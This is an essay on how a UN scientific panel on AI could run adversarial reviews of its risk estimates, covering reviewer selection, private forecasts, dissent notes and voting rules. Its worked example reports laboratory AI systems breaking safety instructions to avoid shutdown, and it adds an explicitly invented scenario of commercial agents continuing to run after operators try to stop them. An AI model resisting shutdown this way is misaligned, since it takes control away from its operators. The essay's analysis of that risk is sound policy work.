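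Before the review starts, somebody has to rewrite each judgment as a question with a date and an outcome that an outsider could check, because otherwise the reviewers will spend their time arguing about what the judgments mean.

The drafting team should not choose the reviewers alone. One workable rule is that two members who disagree about the estimate each nominate three people, and each may strike out one of the other's names without giving a reason. This produces some critics who sincerely think the estimate is too high and others who think it is too low. The experiments on dissent support using such critics rather than appointing a devil's advocate, but nobody has tested the nomination rule itself.

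Reviewers' other interests matter too. Oweke counts four of the UN panel's forty members whose main job is at a big American technology company. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) had already asked for published declarations of interest and rules on recusal in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, though they stressed that they had no evidence of capture. At a minimum, nobody should review a judgment about the products of their own employer or funder.

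### A mandate that runs both ways

A simple invented model shows how much the reviewers' instructions matter. Suppose a panel's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, so the panel overstates risks as often as it understates them. Let an error of 1 mean that an estimate is off by a factor of ten, because estimates of AI risk differ so widely.

| Review | Mean squared error | Average error |
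|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| Halves the underestimates only | 0.625 | 0.2 too high |
| Halves all errors | 0.25 | 0 |
| Raises every estimate by 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 too high |

Halving an error divides its square by four. If the reviewers halve only the underestimates, which are half of the total, the mean squared error is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

The underestimates were too low by an average of 0.8 orders of magnitude and are now too low by 0.4, while the overestimates are still too high by 0.8. Together they average 0.2 too high, so the typical published risk estimate is about 1.6 times what it should be.

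A one-sided review reduces the mean squared error from 1 to 0.625 only if the reviewers can recognise underestimates. If they instead raise every estimate by 0.5, whatever the evidence, they add 0.5² to the mean squared error and bring it to 1.25.

Most reviewers are somewhere in between. Suppose they raise the estimates they object to by 0.5 and leave the rest unchanged. They then reduce the error only if they object to underestimates more than about 1.9 times as often as to overestimates. If they object to 80% of the underestimates and 40% of the overestimates, the error falls from 1 to 0.99, which is hardly worth the effort. If they object to only 20% of the overestimates instead, it falls to 0.89.

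Now suppose one team raises every estimate by 0.5 and a second team lowers every estimate by 0.5. The changes cancel out, and the error stays at 1. In this model, a balanced team does no harm even if its members have no skill, but it needs skill to reduce the error. The mandate should be to find where an estimate is wrong in either direction, and every reviewer should have to write down the best evidence on both sides.

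### Private estimates, shared evidence and cross-examination

Members should write down their own probabilities before they discuss a judgment. For its first report, the UN panel instead drafted collectively. Members could attend every working group's meetings, and most of them met two or three times a week. Co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 scientists have to agree they "build toward the center", and that governments would be receiving "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

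This candid statement implies that the printed text is not the panel's best estimate. If five members put a risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, their middle estimate is 10%, but the strongest warning all five can endorse is that the risk is at least 1%. A reader who knows this might raise every risk estimate in the report, but would have to guess by how much. Readers would not have to guess if the panel published its members' private estimates.

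The reviewers then need everything the authors used, including any unpublished company data. Tucker and colleagues point out that the UN panel criticised developers for assessing their own systems but relied heavily on their evidence for its claims about capabilities. A panel can't force a company to open its files, but it can send every developer the same written request for all results of a defined kind, such as every failed shutdown in the past year. It can then publish the names of the companies that refused. If companies choose which results to share, a developer with four worrying tests out of twenty can leave those four out and report only the other sixteen, without saying anything false.

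Two reviewers from opposite sides could read confidential files and publish only the totals. If the reviewers cannot see a piece of evidence, the assessment should not rely on it. No experiment has compared these access rules, so they are a matter of judgment. Team B does show that access alone does not make reviewers accurate.

For the cross-examination, reviewers should put their objections in writing, the authors should answer in writing, and the two sides should then meet for perhaps half a day per judgment. The authors should send their most senior people to avoid the mismatch of 1976, when the agencies sent junior analysts to face famous opponents. It is useful to ask each side what it expects to see within a year that the other side does not. Afterwards, all the members give private estimates again. The forecasting tournaments support cross-examination, since people who discussed their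 reasons forecast better than people who only saw each other's numbers.

### Who decides, and what readers see

At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the panel settles real scientific disagreements and how its reports will reflect them. Ressa answered that any member can challenge wording, add evidence or record that they can't support a passage as worded, and that "dissent stays visible". Ressa didn't say who decides when members still disagree. Readers of the July report can't see who objected to what, so Ressa may have meant that dissent stays visible to the other members.

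An arbiter whom both sides accept should check that every objection has a real answer and that the authors have corrected any factual mistakes, but nobody needs to rule on the probability itself. The members' second set of estimates is then the result, and the chair can edit the prose but not the numbers. The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say on substance when its advisers disagree. That is a reasonable way to finish a chapter on time, but using it here would let one person set the probability of a catastrophe.

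The panel should publish each objection with the authors' reply and any resulting changes. Any member or reviewer who still disagrees should be able to add a dissent note of up to 200 words, printed beside the disputed judgment and repeated in the summary. The note should give the dissenter's own probability, the reason for it, and the evidence that would change it, so a note that only calls the text too negative would not qualify.

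The panel should keep both sets of estimates and score them when the questions resolve, because the difference between the two scores shows whether members became more accurate during the review. If reviews improve the Brier score by 0.02 on average, and the change on a single question typically varies by 0.1 either way, the panel would need about 100 resolved forecasts to be fairly confident that the improvement was not luck. That would take 20 years at five forecasts a year. Attaching four questions to each judgment instead of one would cut the wait to about five years, or somewhat longer if the answers depend on the same causes.

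### Voting rules and footnotes for governments

The most detailed proposal for handling dissent on the UN panel came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, before the panel existed. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested that a committee of 15 to 20 independent experts write the annual report. A council of 40 member states would then approve it, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Any state on the council could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the experts' text would require the votes of two-thirds of the council.

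With 40 states, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes, so 14 states could protect the experts' wording from the other 26. This protects the wording much better than the IPCC's consensus rule, under which a few governments can hold up a sentence in a summary. But the same 14 states could presumably block approval of the report, and any 27 could replace the experts' probability with one they preferred.

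Morse and colleagues say that the power to amend the text is meant to encourage political buy-in. A government's vote shows whether it finds a sentence acceptable, and it may dislike a sentence because it is true. State footnotes also encourage buy-in, because they let a government object without blocking everyone else. They would improve accuracy only if the government also had to give a probability and a reason. The experts would have no footnotes, although they are more likely than governments to know where an estimate is weak.

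Another of their suggestions would do more for accuracy. The experts would include "all credible positions" on an issue, which would show readers how uncertain the answer is. But someone would have to decide which positions are credible, and a majority could use that power to leave out an awkward minority view. Private estimates would help because they would show how many members hold each position, and a position held by six members is hard to dismiss.

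The General Assembly did not adopt the council of states. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted a loose link between governments and the panel, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). That objection was to the panel's existence, so a right to add footnotes would not have resolved it.

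Newer proposals are mostly about openness. In the same debate, Britain urged the members to agree on how to handle disagreements and to publish the procedure. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to define what counts as consensus, present competing positions, publish its answers to expert feedback and use calibrated terms for confidence. Outsiders need these changes to check an estimate, though the changes would not correct it by themselves. Tucker and colleagues work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, which had proposed a separate scientific advisory board for oversight and peer review in its own submission to the UN (AI Policy Lab, 2025). That board could run an adversarial review if its members had the right mandate.

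### From a draft sentence to a printed one

An annual report due in May leaves enough time for a review if the panel starts the previous October:

| When | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| October | Choose five judgments and rewrite them as questions | Evidence that vague words hide disagreement; the number five is judgment |
| November | Collect private estimates and appoint reviewers from both sides | Experiments favour sincere critics; the nomination rule is judgment |
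| December and January | Gather and read the evidence, including company files | Judgment |
| February | Exchange objections and replies, then meet | Tournaments support discussion with reasons; the format is judgment |
| March | Collect second estimates; arbiter checks the replies | Judgment |
| April | Write the text and the dissent notes | Evidence that readers misjudge words without numbers; placing dissents in the summary rests on a few cases |
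| May | Publish | |
| Every January | Score the forecasts that have resolved | Evidence that scores identify better forecasters; their effect on a panel is untested |

For example, the United Nations panel noted in its July report that AI systems in laboratories had violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and wrote that similar behaviour "may pose challenges to evaluation and oversight methods". Hardly anyone could disagree with that claim, but it is too vague to ever be scored as right or wrong.

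In October, the panel turns the sentence into a question. At some point in 2028, will an AI agent in commercial use keep running for at least 24 hours after its operators try to stop it, without anyone having told it to? (Everything from here on is invented.) In November, 24 of the 40 members give estimates below 10%, with a median of 3%. The other 16 members' estimates have a median of 50%.

Over the winter, five of six developers hand over their records. In the past year 12 agents kept running after a command to stop, none of them for more than an hour. The reviewers who find the draft too alarming argue that these failures were trivial and that the laboratory tests were contrived. Their opponents answer that there may be ten times as many agents in 2028, and so 120 failures. If one failure in a hundred lasts a whole day, the chance of at least one such case is

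1 − 0.99¹²⁰ ≈ 70%

If only one in ten thousand does, the chance is about 1%. The records barely help to choose between these rates, because 12 short failures in a row have an 89% chance under the higher rate and 99.9% under the lower one. Both sides now see that they disagree about how often failures last, and that the developers should record the length of every failure from now on.

In March the lower group's median rises to 5% and the upper group's falls to 35%. The panel prints this in May:

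> In laboratory tests, some AI systems have broken safety instructions in order to keep running. The panel considered whether, during 2028, an AI agent in commercial use will run for at least 24 hours after its operators try to stop it, without anyone having told it to. Twenty-four members put the chance below 10% (median 5%) and 16 put it above 10% (median 35%). Five of six developers supplied records, which list 12 failures to shut down an agent in the past year, each lasting less than an hour. Members disagree mainly about how many failures will last longer as agents become more capable. Most expect a single case to do little damage. The reviewers' objections and the authors' replies follow.

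One member adds a dissent note: "I put this at 1%. I would go to 20% if any developer reported a failure of six hours." In January 2029 the panel scores everyone's forecasts. If no agent has run for that long, a forecast of 5% scores 0.0025 and one of 35% scores about 0.12. If an agent has, the same forecasts score about 0.90 and 0.42.

### Objections to the procedure

Critics feared that climate red teams would create false balance. The same could happen here if 38 members of a panel agree and two don't, but the review team is split three against three. The panel should use equal numbers only to search for errors, and should publish how all its members split. Newspapers may still interview one person from each side, as they already can without a review.

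States and companies could try to capture the process. In February, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, alleging that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a state-owned bank. Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude company researchers, who know things about AI systems that nobody else does. Morse and colleagues would keep people with current industry ties off the main committee but allow up to three in each working group. Collecting members' estimates privately limits the damage further. If four company employees on a panel of 40 all say 0% when they believe 10%, the panel's average falls by only one percentage point, whereas one determined member can hold up a text that needs consensus until the others soften a sentence.

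Delay is a more serious problem for AI than for most subjects. The IPCC's assessments take six or seven years, while the UN panel must report every year. The timetable above adds little delay, because the review covers only five judgments and can run while ordinary reviewers read the rest. If a dispute needs longer, the panel can publish on time, mark the judgment as under review, and issue the result later as one of the short thematic briefs its mandate allows.

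Leaks did a lot of harm in 1976, when newspapers got Team B's conclusions without the government analysts' replies. A panel can reduce the damage by keeping objections and replies in a single document, so that there is no separate critics' report to leak. It should also promise to publish everything on a fixed date, which makes an early copy less valuable. A company could still profit from early news of a finding about its products. The European Union has asked for safeguards to keep organisations affiliated with panel members away from the panel's internal deliberations.

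Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. A reviewer who wants to know whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen may have to read the model's instructions, and a reviewer of cyber risks may have to see a working attack. One qualified reader from each side could examine such material in a secure room. The panel would then publish their two probabilities and whether they agreed, without describing the dangerous method. Readers would have to take more on trust, so the panel should say plainly that outsiders could not check the evidence. It could still score the forecasts, because the outcome would be public.

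The hardest objection to answer is that reviewers may share the authors' assumptions. Suppose half of the mean squared error in the earlier model comes from a belief that everyone in the field holds. Reviewers from that field could remove every other error and still only reduce the total from 1 to 0.5. The panel can recruit some reviewers from other fields who have good forecasting records, and ask them for an estimate before they read the draft. But that may not be enough, since the AI experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament both underestimated AI progress. A review team drawn equally from the two groups would probably have accepted a forecast that was too slow, and the panel would have found the mistake only when it scored the results.
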